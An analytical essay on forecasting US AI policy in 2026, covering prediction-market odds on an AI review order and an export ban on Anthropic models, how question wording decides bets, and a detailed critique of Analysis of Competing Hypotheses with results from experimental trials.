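Octagon AI (2026), a service that automatically summarises betting markets, tracked prices on Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on events. On 5 May, the price of a bet that there would be a review order before 2027 rose from 37% to 66%. Octagon AI attributed the rise partly to voluntary testing agreements that the government had just made with three AI companies, since these were concrete steps towards oversight. The next day the price fell to 48%, and Octagon AI attributed the fall mainly to the same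 agreements, since they made an order less necessary. Both explanations are plausible, but the agreements could explain a rise or a fall equally well, so they don't explain either change.

By 9 May, traders gave an order an 18% chance of coming before June, 38% before July and 55% before the end of the year. The White House invited technology executives to a signing on 21 May, then cancelled it after several industry leaders lobbied against the order overnight. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The next day, the news site Tech Policy Press ran the headline "Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal".

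Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The main change, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), was that companies could give the government access for up to 30 days before release to other partners, down from 90. The White House had also delayed the December order after a draft leaked and members of Congress objected, then issued a revised version (Morrison Foerster, 2025). One precedent is not enough to establish a base rate, but it was a reason to doubt that cancelling the ceremony meant the order had been abandoned.

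The new order seemed to rule out compulsory control. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes a voluntary framework and disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Fortune (2026) reports that the White House posted "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models" on the day of the signing. In a Lawfare discussion in May, the former White House adviser Dean Ball and the host had already considered why the executive branch lacked clear legal authority to make companies submit models for vetting.

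Ten days later, on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a particular company that it needs an export licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered any transfer of the Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

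The order's disclaimer did not cover an export ban. It applies only to the section on the voluntary framework, and a later clause preserves agencies' other legal powers, so the disclaimer was weak evidence against a ban. The later clause was no reason to expect one either, because executive orders routinely include it whether or not an agency is planning something. The argument about legal authority had a similar gap, since it concerned vetting before release, and Commerce used export law against models that were already on sale.

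Outsiders had almost no procedural clues. According to Kalshi, Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive phoned US officials about it on the Thursday. The letter went out the next day. Anthropic maintained that the technique was narrow and revealed only what other public models could also find.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that industry insiders reacted with disbelief and quickly offered explanations. Some thought the administration was punishing Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, and in February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using them. A security researcher argued that Anthropic had described its product as a weapon so often that the government believed it. Ball could not tell whether the motive was hostility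 to the company or extreme caution about national security.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government later asked OpenAI, too, to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. This request is more likely if officials were worried about powerful models in general than if they only wanted to hurt Anthropic. It is modest evidence, because OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received an order.

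Whether the ban was a surprise depends on what counts as a forecast of it. On 19 April, traders on Manifold gave a 22% chance that the US would enact export controls on some generative AI software before 2027. If the risk was the same every day, that implies about a 5% chance by 12 June, which would make the ban a surprise. But those traders may not have had a letter to one company in mind. If so, their forecast doesn't show how likely they thought the ban was. On a related question, Manifold traders gave a 77% chance of software export controls on frontier models by 2028. The two estimates are consistent only if the risk was going to rise steeply after 2026, so neither deserves much trust.

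### When the wording decides

Many people expected the government to back down over Fable 5 by the end of June. It did, but whether they won their bets depended on the exact question they had bet on.

On 16 June, CryptoSlate's *Will the US government rescind its ban on all foreign use* (2026) reported that bettors on Polymarket gave a 49% chance that the government would rescind the ban by 30 June. In the same week, traders on Kalshi gave a 57% chance that Anthropic would restore access before 1 July. By 24 June, Polymarket bettors gave a 41% chance that access would be restored by 30 June, according to Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?*, though so few people were betting that this number means little.

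Late on 30 June, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day (post quoted in Willison, 2026). Under the published rules, the ban ended in time, but access came back a day late. A forecaster who was confident that the dispute would be over by the end of June, and gave each event an 80% chance of happening by then, would have scored 0.04 on the first and 0.64 on the second.

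The day it took to switch the model back on mattered more than the possibility of a release only for Americans. Before the event, that possibility might have made restoring access seem the easier condition to meet. Polymarket's rules would have accepted such a release, and Anthropic could in principle have offered one with the ban still in place.

Wording also mattered for the executive order. Polymarket's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by...?* (2026) required Trump to create "a federal process for reviewing or approving the public release" of new models. The order missed the 31 May deadline by two days. For the 30 June deadline, the question was whether a voluntary scheme qualified. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's trades, shows people buying "yes" at about 25% just after the signing. They had the text of the order and still thought it probably would not count.

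On Kalshi, only an action the president signed could count. The letter of 12 June came from the Commerce Secretary, so it would not have qualified, even though it did far more to control a model's release than the order did.

The government's treatment of OpenAI raises a similar difficulty. Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* put the chance at 40%, but it can resolve "yes" only if a government body "legally required" the restriction. A request would not count, even if the company felt unable to refuse. By August, Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* was arguing that the framework was voluntary in name only. If that advocacy group is right, questions about formal powers could keep resolving "no" while the government gains much of the control they were meant to detect.

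Better rules can prevent some of this. During the moratorium debate, a trader on Manifold had to ask whether Cruz's rewritten version would count. A later Manifold question, *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation* (2025), avoids this ambiguity by explicitly counting any ban that is a condition for more than $10 billion of federal funding in most states. Forecasters can also list the most likely compromises, such as a waiver or a partial restoration, and check each against the rules before choosing a number.

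### Nardo's comparison of politics and technology

*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 1 December 2026) argued that people with strong records in AI forecasting should expect to do worse from then on. "Alpha" is a finance term for an edge over everyone else. Nardo thinks these forecasters got theirs mainly by extending trends in AI capabilities and taking the results seriously, even when they sounded like science fiction. Politics, the economy and culture will increasingly affect what happens with AI, and no trend line shows whether the US and China will negotiate or how the public will react to an accident.

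The main evidence is "What 2026 Looks Like", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the writers of AI 2027, published in 2021. Nardo goes through it claim by claim, drawing partly on an interview in which Kokotajlo reviewed it:

| Claim in "What 2026 Looks Like" | Nardo's verdict |
|---|---|
| Text predictors become chatbots, then agents and teams of agents | Right |
| By 2023, revenue is high enough to recoup training runs of over $100 million | Right |
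| The largest training run of 2024 takes about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations | Right |
| 2026 is the age of the AI assistant | Right |
| Chatbots talk about their feelings, and companies shape what they say | Right |
| AI propaganda surges | Wrong |
| The internet splits into ideological blocs | Wrong |
| AI censorship and personalised feeds sort people into bubbles | Wrong |
| AI persuasion changes people's political views | Wrong |

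Nardo describes the first five as mostly technical and the last four as mostly political or cultural. If five of the nine claims were going to come true and the subject made no difference, the chance that they would be the first five is 1 in 126. But Nardo chose and sorted the claims after the outcomes were known, to illustrate an argument, so this low probability is not strong evidence that the subject matters.

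The sorting is also debatable. Kokotajlo was right about revenue, which is an economic matter, and about what companies let chatbots say about their feelings, which is at least partly a cultural one. The miss on persuasion might belong on the technical side, since persuasion depends partly on what the models can do.

The four failures may also be a single mistake, since all of them overestimate how much AI would change what people read and believe. Kokotajlo says the propaganda did happen, but less than he had feared. The propaganda prediction would have scored above zero with the kind of partial credit that AI Futures Project gave AI 2027.

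Nardo adds that AI 2027 was roughly right about technical progress but wrong to expect China to centralise its AI companies by mid-2026. Kokotajlo also helped write that scenario, so its error about China is weak evidence about other forecasters. Many of them forecast technology badly, as Todd's review found. The people who forecast capabilities well were those who trusted the trends.

Results from elsewhere are mixed. The AI Digest respondents were almost exact on two of the five benchmarks, but they did badly on revenue and expected more than three times as much public concern about technology as there was. The Manifold traders did well on SB 1047, and the volunteers in the US geopolitical tournament did well on political events, but their questions had fixed options and short deadlines, unlike most on Nardo's list.

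Nardo's last piece of evidence is that AI 2027 is less precise than the 2021 scenario. It has wide ranges of dates and two endings, although a team spent months on it and looked only about two years ahead. Nardo attributes this to politics being harder to predict. But Kokotajlo could equally have become more careful about stating uncertainty, in which case the vaguer forecast might be the better one.

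A fairer comparison would use dated probabilities for political and technical questions with the same deadlines. It would score each set against a simple rule, such as assuming no change for laws and an unbroken trend for benchmarks, because raw scores could mislead. Most bills fail, so a forecaster who gave every AI bill a 5% chance would get excellent Brier scores without knowing anything about politics.

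## Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, step by step

Richards Heuer became interested in rival explanations through the case of Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected to the United States. A string of suspicious events seemed to show that the KGB had sent Nosenko to spread disinformation. According to *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018), Heuer concluded that American intelligence had made too little effort to explain those events in any other way. He later developed ACH, originally to analyse deception.

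According to Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, most analysts pick the answer that seems most likely, check whether the evidence fits it, and stop if it does. But most of this evidence usually fits other answers too. Few people can mentally compare several answers against a dozen pieces of evidence, so analysts using ACH do it on paper, in eight steps.

In this invented example, a company has finished a new model but delays its release without giving a reason. A forecaster wants to know the reason because it affects how long the delay is likely to last.

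### Building the matrix

In step 1, the forecaster lists every explanation worth considering, ideally with help from people who think differently, and judges none of them until the list is complete. This step is meant to keep the forecaster from overlooking the right explanation. Heuer warns against dropping an explanation just because nothing supports it yet, since a company that was hiding something would try not to leave evidence. The forecaster ends up with three explanations: a safety test failed (S), computing capacity is short (C), or the company is waiting for a better moment in the market (M). The explanations must be mutually exclusive, so each is defined as the main reason for the delay.

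In step 2, the forecaster lists the evidence, including their own assumptions and anything that should have happened but hasn't. People mostly notice what gets reported, and they often don't realise how much an unstated assumption affects their judgement. To find the gaps, the forecaster asks of each explanation what else should be visible if it were true. In this case, the evidence is that the company has hired outside testers, it has raised the prices of its existing models, and its executives have said nothing about the delay.

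In step 3, the forecaster draws a matrix with the explanations across the top and the clues down the side, then fills it in one row at a time. Working along the rows matters because it makes the forecaster ask how well a clue fits every explanation, including the ones they don't believe. In the version that Mandel and colleagues describe, the ratings run from −2 (highly inconsistent) through 0 (neutral or not applicable) to +2 (highly consistent). Here the forecaster compares the explanations within each row and gives the best fit a +2:

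| Clue | Failed test (S) | Short capacity (C) | Market timing (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company hires outside testers | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Prices of existing models rise | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Executives stay silent | +1 | +1 | +1 |

In step 4, the forecaster removes clues that do not help distinguish between the explanations, because a long list of them could make a favourite explanation look well supported. The executives' silence fits all three explanations equally well, so the forecaster deletes that row. In Heuer's example, a made-up matrix about whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing in 1993, Saddam Hussein's public statements were worthless as evidence because he might say he would or would not retaliate, whatever he intended. The forecaster keeps the deleted clues on a separate list and checks whether any explanations need rewording, merging or adding.

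### Scoring the explanations

In step 5, the forecaster adds up only the negative ratings in each column. A failed test (S) and a capacity shortage (C) tie for first place with −1 each, and market timing (M) comes last with −2. Leaving out the positive ratings is meant to counter people's habit of collecting support for what they already believe.

In Heuer's looser original version, analysts could mark the cells however they liked. The count of minuses gave only a rough ranking, which they were supposed to adjust for the importance of each clue. "You, not the matrix, must make the decision," he wrote. Later versions are more mechanical. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes software that converts the analyst's choices into numbers and calculates the scores.

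Some versions also adjust for how credible a clue is. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes one in which a −1 becomes −1.4 if the clue is highly credible and −0.7 if its credibility is low. If the price rise is on the company's website but the outside testers are only a rumour, S falls to −1.4 and C rises to −0.7, which breaks the tie.

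Step 6 tests how much the ranking depends on a few clues, because a conclusion often depends on an assumption that nobody has checked. Here the ranking depends on both clues. If the testers are on a routine annual contract, their row drops out and C leads with a score of 0. If the company had planned the price rise a year ago, S leads instead.

In step 7, the forecaster reports the relative likelihood of every explanation, not just the most likely one, and says why the others are less likely. Heuer points out that "probably true" could mean anything from 55% to 85%, so a reader who is told only the most likely explanation may not realise how likely it is to be wrong. In step 8, the forecaster writes down which future events would change the conclusion. For example, if the company opens a large new data centre and still doesn't release the model, a capacity shortage becomes less likely. Writing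 this down beforehand makes it harder to explain the event away afterwards.

### The same case with probabilities

Now suppose the forecaster had started with a probability for each explanation, and had estimated how probable each clue would be if that explanation were true. Bayes' rule then multiplies the numbers in each column and divides each product by the total of all three:

| | Failed test (S) | Short capacity (C) | Market timing (M) |
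|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the clues | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Outside testers | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Price rise | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Silence | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Product | 0.0084 | 0.0420 | 0.0063 |
| Product divided by the total, 0.0567 | 15% | 74% | 11% |

The silence multiplies every column by 0.7, so it doesn't change their proportions. ACH and Bayes' rule agree on this, but ACH has S and C tied, while Bayes' rule makes C five times as likely as S.

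Part of that gap comes from the starting probabilities. If the forecaster gives each explanation a starting probability of one third, the products are 0.014, 0.028 and 0.007, which add up to 0.049. The probabilities are then 29% for S, 57% for C and 14% for M. C is still twice as likely as S, so the starting probabilities don't account for the whole gap.

The rest comes from the strength of the clues. Outside testers are twice as likely under S as under C, but a price rise is four times as likely under C as under S, so together the clues favour C by 2 to 1. Multiplying this by the odds before the clues, which were 2.5 to 1 for C, gives 5 to 1 for C.

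### Objections to the scoring

ACH has no step for setting starting probabilities. A forecaster who knew that most delays at this company came from capacity shortages would have nowhere to record that, except perhaps as another row in the matrix. Pope and Jøsang (2005), in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic*, repeat an example of krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country. An analyst might take the gas as a sign of a nuclear enrichment programme, but oil companies also use it to test pipelines for leaks, so an oil-rich country would probably have some whether or not it was enriching uranium.

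The score also ignores supporting evidence. Suppose the forecaster notices that the testers are a weaker clue than the price rise and lowers their rating from +2 to +1. Adding up all the ratings would now put C ahead, at +1 against 0 for S. The ACH score wouldn't change, because it excludes positive ratings. Mandel and colleagues give a more extreme example with five clues. One hypothesis has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH ranks the second higher, even though its only positive rating is 1.

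They suspect that the rule comes from misapplying the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. That argument works for a universal claim such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan disproves. But hardly any single clue could rule out a claim about why one company delayed one model.

Still, there is a good reason to look for evidence against an explanation. No clue can have a probability above 100%, so a clue can be 20 times as probable under one explanation as under another only if its probability under the other is 5% or less. A very strong clue is therefore always strong evidence against some explanation. Most clues about AI companies are much weaker, and for those, how much the probabilities differ matters more than which cells contain a minus.

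Forecasters can also delete too many clues. A clue with a probability of 0.9 under one explanation and 0.6 under another is consistent with both, so a forecaster might well remove it as useless. But it favours the first explanation by 1.5 to 1, and four unrelated clues like it would together favour that explanation by about 5 to 1.

Critics also object that nobody has defined "consistent". Mandel and Tetlock list several possible meanings, including how probable the clue is if the explanation is true, how probable the explanation is given the clue, and whether one strictly follows from the other. The first two can differ widely. The probability of outside testers if a test failed is 60%, but the probability that a test failed, given only the news about the testers, is 33%. Analysts may also just judge how well the clue resembles the explanation, which is the habit that misleads people about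 Linda the bank teller. Mandel and Tetlock suspect that this is the most common reading, and point out that a method meant to reduce bias would then encourage it.

The tie between S and C depends on this vagueness. The forecaster gave −1 to testers under C, which had a probability of 0.3, and also to a price rise under S, which had a probability of 0.1. Another forecaster with the same beliefs might call anything at 0.1 or below highly inconsistent and rate it −2. S would then score −2, C −1 and M −3, which would put C alone in the lead.

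Heuer had suggested avoiding this in some cases by filling each cell with the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true, which is the probability used in Bayes' rule. According to Dhami and colleagues, a British Defence Intelligence handbook has analysts make a similar judgement, but convert their answers to scores from 0 to 4 and add them up. This method also counts supporting evidence, though adding scores is not the same as multiplying probabilities. *Before the Action* (2026), which tests how well language models come up with hypotheses, still includes ACH instructions that follow the older rule of ranking hypotheses by the least disconfirming evidence.

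### Clues that repeat each other

Suppose the company also tightens its usage limits, and the forecaster adds a row for this with the same ratings as the price rise. S drops to −2 and M to −3, while C stays at −1 and now leads. But if the company always changes prices and limits together, the new row adds no information.

The forecaster could just as easily have split the other clue, giving "the company hired a testing laboratory" and "the laboratory received the model" a row each. That would take C to −2 and leave S in the lead at −1. The way analysts divide up the evidence can shape the result, which Otzipka and Volbert (2026) list among the known concerns about ACH in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*.

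Bayes' rule does not automatically prevent double counting. A forecaster who multiplies by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 a second time will raise C from 74% to 92% for no reason. To avoid this, the forecaster has to ask how probable the new limits are *given that prices have risen*. If the answer is 100% under every explanation, C stays at 74%. An ACH matrix has no place for that question, because each cell links a clue to an explanation, not to another clue. Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues (2005), in *Extending Heuer’s Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis*, consider this gap especially serious for rumours and deception. They propose turning the matrix into a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show what depends on what and have probabilities attached.

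### When the true explanation is missing

In the invented case, suppose that a government agency privately asked the company to wait (G), and the forecaster didn't think of this explanation. It is a realistic one, since the US government made a similar request when it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. With either method, the forecaster will then divide their confidence among three wrong explanations. The 74% for C assumes that S, C or M is true.

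Now the company stops selling its existing models to foreign customers. The forecaster gives this a probability of only 0.02 under each of the three explanations. Because the probabilities are equal, Bayes' rule leaves the three percentages unchanged, and a forecaster who follows step 4 mechanically will delete this evidence. But evidence that fits none of the explanations is the best sign that one is missing, so a careful forecaster would go back to step 1.

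If G had been on the list, it would have ranked first. Suppose G starts at 5% and the others shrink in proportion, to 19%, 47.5% and 28.5%. If G has the same probabilities as S for the first three clues, and 0.6 for the halt in foreign sales, it ends at 54%, with C at 34%, S at 7% and M at 5%. G also ranks first under ACH. With the new clue rated −2 for S, C and M and +2 for G, G scores −1, S and C score −3, and M scores −4.

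The executives' silence may matter again too. If the agency had insisted on secrecy, silence would be certain under G instead of 70% likely, and the probability of G would rise to 63%. Deleted clues are worth keeping because they may become useful when the list of explanations changes.

Heuer uses India's 1998 nuclear tests to illustrate the problem. American intelligence had reported no indication that India would test soon. Heuer argues that an analyst using ACH would certainly have listed the possibility that India was planning a test and hiding the preparations, and would then have asked whether evidence of a well-hidden plan was likely to turn up. This is easier to say in hindsight. In Step 1, analysts look for more explanations, but they may still miss the right one.

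A forecaster can add "something else" to the list of explanations and give it a probability of, say, 10%. Estimating how probable a clue would be under an unnamed explanation is hard, but the extra column at least keeps the named explanations from adding up to 100%.

### The case for using ACH

Heuer thought the main advantage of ACH was that it makes analysts consider less likely explanations more fairly. He never promised that it would produce the right answer, and said that analysts who use it commonly become less sure of what they thought they knew. A forecaster who would otherwise have stopped at "they're short of chips" has to consider failed tests and market timing, and might also think of a government request. This benefit comes from the list and the matrix, so it doesn't depend on the scoring rule.

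The matrix is also a record that other people can check. If two forecasters disagree about the delay, they can compare their matrices and may find that they differ only on what the price rise means. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that such records let reviewers revisit a judgement as events develop, and that this feedback helps analysts improve. Someone could also look up which clue misled a forecaster of AI development, instead of relying on memory. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a tool in which an AI system fills in the matrix and lists the most diagnostic evidence first. The analyst can inspect the sources, change any rating or set evidence aside.

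The probabilities in the Bayesian version are guesses, and the ratings in an ACH matrix are guesses about the same things. Nobody has a record of how often companies with capacity shortages raise their prices. If the forecaster had put that at 0.2 instead of 0.4, C would have come out at 59% instead of 74%. The ACH ratings are harder to check because nobody knows exactly what a −1 means. A forecaster can keep most of what Heuer wanted by using his list and matrix, filling the cells with rough probabilities, and checking whether the ranking stays the same when those probabilities change.

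In 2010, members of an online forum for intelligence educators suggested testing ACH experimentally. Heuer replied that common sense was enough to show that starting with several hypotheses and looking for evidence inconsistent with them would generally improve analysis. Mandel and Tetlock quote him as saying he would be inclined to ignore any test that did not exactly replicate how intelligence agencies use the method, or should use it.

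## What trials of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses found

One experiment came fairly close to Heuer's standard for a fair test. At a British intelligence organisation, the regular trainers gave 25 randomly chosen analysts a half-day course in ACH. These analysts then used ACH on the exercise about a detained man who belongs to one of four invented tribes. Another 25 from the same intake did the exercise before taking the course, using any approach they liked. The 50 analysts had been in the job for 14 months on average.

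From the sizes of the tribes and the man's twelve traits, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that he is Conda, 31% Dengo, 15% Bango and 8% Acanda, if the traits are unrelated within each tribe. Mandel and colleagues compared the analysts' probabilities with these figures, and Dhami and colleagues went through their written working. (Some totals are below 25 because an analyst gave no conclusion or left too little working to check.)

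| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Named the right tribe as the most likely | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Took the sizes of the tribes into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Final answer agreed with their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the clues | 0.68 | 0.17 |

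The ACH group's probabilities were slightly less accurate than the other group's, but this could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that would fit the data, runs from ACH being 2 points more accurate to 11 points less accurate. Both groups did badly. For comparison, probabilities picked at random would have been off by 33 points.

ACH clearly helped analysts see which clues were useful, meaning which ones most improved the chance of naming the right tribe. Filling in a matrix row by row ought to help with this, and the improvement is the most definite benefit in any of these trials. But ACH did not make the analysts' final probabilities more accurate. Among analysts without ACH, those who judged the clues well also tended to give more accurate probabilities, while in the ACH group the two were almost unrelated. Mandel and colleagues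 had not expected this and want the finding to be replicated.

They suspect the scoring rule, which ignores supporting evidence. But Dhami and colleagues found that only five of the 25 analysts using ACH had followed that rule. Nineteen added up evidence for and against each tribe, although their training had told them not to. Army intelligence officers in a 2007 study also resisted using ACH after training and repeated instructions. The five-point rating scale, which turned exact percentages into rough categories, is a likelier cause. Of the 25 analysts using ACH, 20 had at least two tribes tied, compared with three of the 16 analysts not using ACH whose rankings Dhami and colleagues could check. Only one of the 25 applied the scale consistently from clue to clue.

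Sixteen of the 25 analysts in the comparison group drew a matrix without being asked, so the experiment partly compared ACH with their own versions of it.

### Was the exercise fair to ACH?

ACH has no step for base rates, and leaving them out made people's answers less accurate in this exercise. If the four tribes had been the same size, the twelve clues would have made Acanda the most likely tribe, at 36%, with Conda just behind at 33%. Acanda drops to 8% only because it makes up a twentieth of the population. ACH might well have looked better with tribes of equal size, but forecasters of AI seldom face explanations that start out equally likely, so the weakness would matter to them too.

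Another objection is that real evidence never comes with exact percentages. Mandel and colleagues reply that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to help with a less clear one. That does not quite follow, because converting exact figures to a five-point scale loses more information than converting a vague impression does.

### Correcting the answers afterwards

A simple correction helped much more than ACH did. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities as little as possible to make them add up to 100%. This cut the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15. It also removed nearly all of the difference between the groups, so most of ACH's apparent harm came from probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Averaging all 50 analysts' corrected probabilities then reduced the error to 9 points, 61% below the original error. Averaging just three analysts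 was enough to get most of the gain from averaging.

The 61% is less impressive than it sounds, because even after two rounds of statistical correction, fifty analysts with twelve clues did only about as well as someone copying the tribes' shares of the population. Copying those shares would have produced an average error of 9.5 points, compared with 13.5 for assigning every tribe 25%. Mandel and colleagues also found that averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. But averaging also improved the analysts' ranking of the tribes, which it could not do for random numbers, so their answers contained some real information.

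### Vaguer evidence

Karvetski and Mandel tested ACH on evidence more like what analysts usually get. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and presented six cases of graffiti in which the suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. In one case, a background check found it "likely" that the suspect was a street artist. One informant, whose reliability nobody could judge, said the same, but another, rated completely reliable, said the suspect was in a gang.

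Before seeing the cases, participants had stated what probability each of these descriptions suggested to them. A participant might read "likely" as 75%, and give the doubtful informant a 55% chance of being right and the reliable one 95%. The odds that the suspect is a street artist then start at 3 to 1. The doubtful informant's report multiplies them by 55/45 and the reliable informant's report by 5/95, which leaves a probability of about 16%, so the participant should be 84% sure that the suspect is a gang member. This method tests whether participants' judgments are consistent with their own stated probabilities. The experiment could not measure accuracy because the cases had no true answers.

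ACH made no difference to how closely people met their own standard. The groups with and without ACH were both far too cautious. By their own figures, their probabilities should have averaged 33 points away from 50%, but they averaged only 13 points away after being adjusted to add up to 100%.

Karvetski and Mandel also arranged the cases in mirrored pairs, with the same evidence pointing in opposite directions. A consistent person would give mirrored answers. The answers were off by an average of 22 points with ACH and 18 without, a difference of borderline statistical significance, so ACH may have made people slightly less consistent. ACH users also gave weight to informants with a 50% chance of being right, who add no information when there are only two possibilities. Their ratings leaned towards such an informant's claim about a third as much as they would towards a claim that was certain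 to be true.

These participants had seen a single slide about ACH and then followed on-screen instructions, so the experiment shows little about trained users. Whitesmith's 2019 test is more relevant to them. It used the version of ACH that Britain's Cabinet Office teaches to intelligence analysts, and a scenario based on the intelligence about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. Karvetski and Mandel report that ACH did not reduce participants' bias towards their existing beliefs or the influence of the order in which evidence arrived.

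They also describe an experiment they ran with a third researcher, Irwin, in which mock analysts judged three hypotheses before and after using ACH. The analysts' probabilities were less coherent afterwards, and their pooled answers were less accurate. When two clues were perfectly correlated, people tended to count both in full, and they did so even more when the researchers made the overlap easier to see. A forecaster using ACH could easily make the same mistake by counting a company's price rise and its new usage limits as separate evidence.

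### Does ACH reduce confirmation bias?

Proponents might answer that accuracy is the wrong test, because Heuer's aim was to counter *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek out evidence for what one already believes and give it extra weight. *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (Federation of American Scientists, 2006) reports that an early trial by Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, found a significant advantage for ACH over less formal approaches. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) calls the same results mixed, because ACH helped analysts solve only one of Folker's two problems.

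Paul Lehner and his colleagues published their own experiment in a journal in 2008. It concerned a 1989 explosion in a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa. Nobody has established the cause. The participants, 24 employees of a research company, considered three explanations: a crewman had rammed the bags of powder in too hard, friction had caused a spark, or the gun captain had planted a device. They read 60 pieces of evidence in four batches and divided 100 points among the explanations after each batch. The researchers had arranged the batches so that friction looked weak at first and strongest by the end.

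Cheikes and colleagues measured bias by checking whether people who favoured an explanation went on to rate the next batch of evidence as more supportive of it. The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, which is not a significant difference. Experience seemed to matter, however:

| Experience of intelligence analysis | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |
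| Some | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |

The drop from 0.77 to 0.19 is the best evidence that ACH reduces confirmation bias, but it comes from only 12 people. The significance test treated nine observations from each person as if they came from nine different people, which makes the result seem more certain than it is. Also, the ACH users rated the evidence as they read it, while the other group rated it only at the end. Among experienced analysts, who showed less bias to begin with, ACH had no detectable effect.

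ACH did not make people significantly more willing to change their minds. Both groups still favoured the careless crewman explanation after seeing all 60 pieces of evidence. People using ACH misread neutral evidence about as often as the others did, but they mistook it for support and opposition in roughly equal measure, whereas the others mostly mistook it for support.

Maegherman, Ask and colleagues ran the much larger legal trial, reported in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*. They gave 191 law students a case with one main suspect and let them ask six questions from a list of 24. Some students had learned about ACH, and the rest had received general information about biases. Both groups mostly chose questions that might clear the suspect and gave more weight to the evidence in the suspect's favour. The two groups' estimates of guilt did not differ.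 Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix.

ACH may have had little bias to correct in this trial. *Facilitating falsification in legal decision-making*, a summary of related research, reports that law students already seemed to pay more attention to alternative scenarios than earlier studies had suggested. The comparison group had also just read about bias. ACH therefore did no better than a general warning, which takes less effort, but the trial does not show whether either works better than nothing.

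Trained analysts may not have much confirmation bias for ACH to correct. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) tested 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets on problems where counting only supporting evidence would lead to different choices from weighing both sides. About 66% chose as if they weighed evidence for and against each hypothesis, 19% as if they counted only supporting evidence, and 15% as if they counted only the evidence against each hypothesis, as ACH prescribes.

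People in that last group were the least likely to change their answers on learning that some sources were unreliable. Only a third did, compared with 98% of those who weighed both sides. But the group had just nine people, and one careless choice could have put someone in it by mistake.

The same paper includes an experiment on the layout of the matrix, in which 161 staff and students at a British university were given a matrix with the ratings already filled in, or the same evidence written out as text. Hypothesis A had 9 points of support and 10 against, while B had 6 points of support and 4 against, so anyone who weighed both sides should have chosen B. When the hypotheses were in columns, as in ACH, 62% chose A, compared with 39% when the hypotheses were in rows and 67% when the evidence was written as text. Dhami and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to read along a row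 and finish with one hypothesis before starting the next. Turning the matrix on its side is easy for a forecaster, but a single problem is weak evidence that it helps.

### How much the negative results prove

In 2017, Coulthart reviewed twelve structured techniques and judged that ACH worked and that the evidence for it was strong. Mandel and colleagues quote this verdict but reject it because the studies available at the time were small and almost none had measured accuracy. By 2024, seven articles had reported six experiments on ACH, which together showed little or no overall benefit and possibly some harm, although parts of the method may be useful. Mandel, a prominent critic of ACH, worked on three of the six. The other three, by separate teams, also found little benefit, except for inexperienced participants in the battleship study.

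Small samples weaken some of these findings more than others. With 25 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is large, about 0.8 standard deviations. In the British trial, that would be around 8 points of error, so the 4- or 5-point disadvantage it found for ACH is only weak evidence of harm. It is stronger evidence against a large benefit, because the confidence interval includes improvements of at most about 2 points. The number of analysts who named the right tribe is much less informative, since it is consistent with anything from ACH lowering the success rate by 24 percentage points to raising it by 29.

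The trials with 191 and 227 people could have detected effects about half as large, but they did not measure accuracy. In one, researchers recorded which questions students asked and how guilty they thought the suspect was. The other had no true answers to score against. So the best evidence on accuracy comes from small trials.

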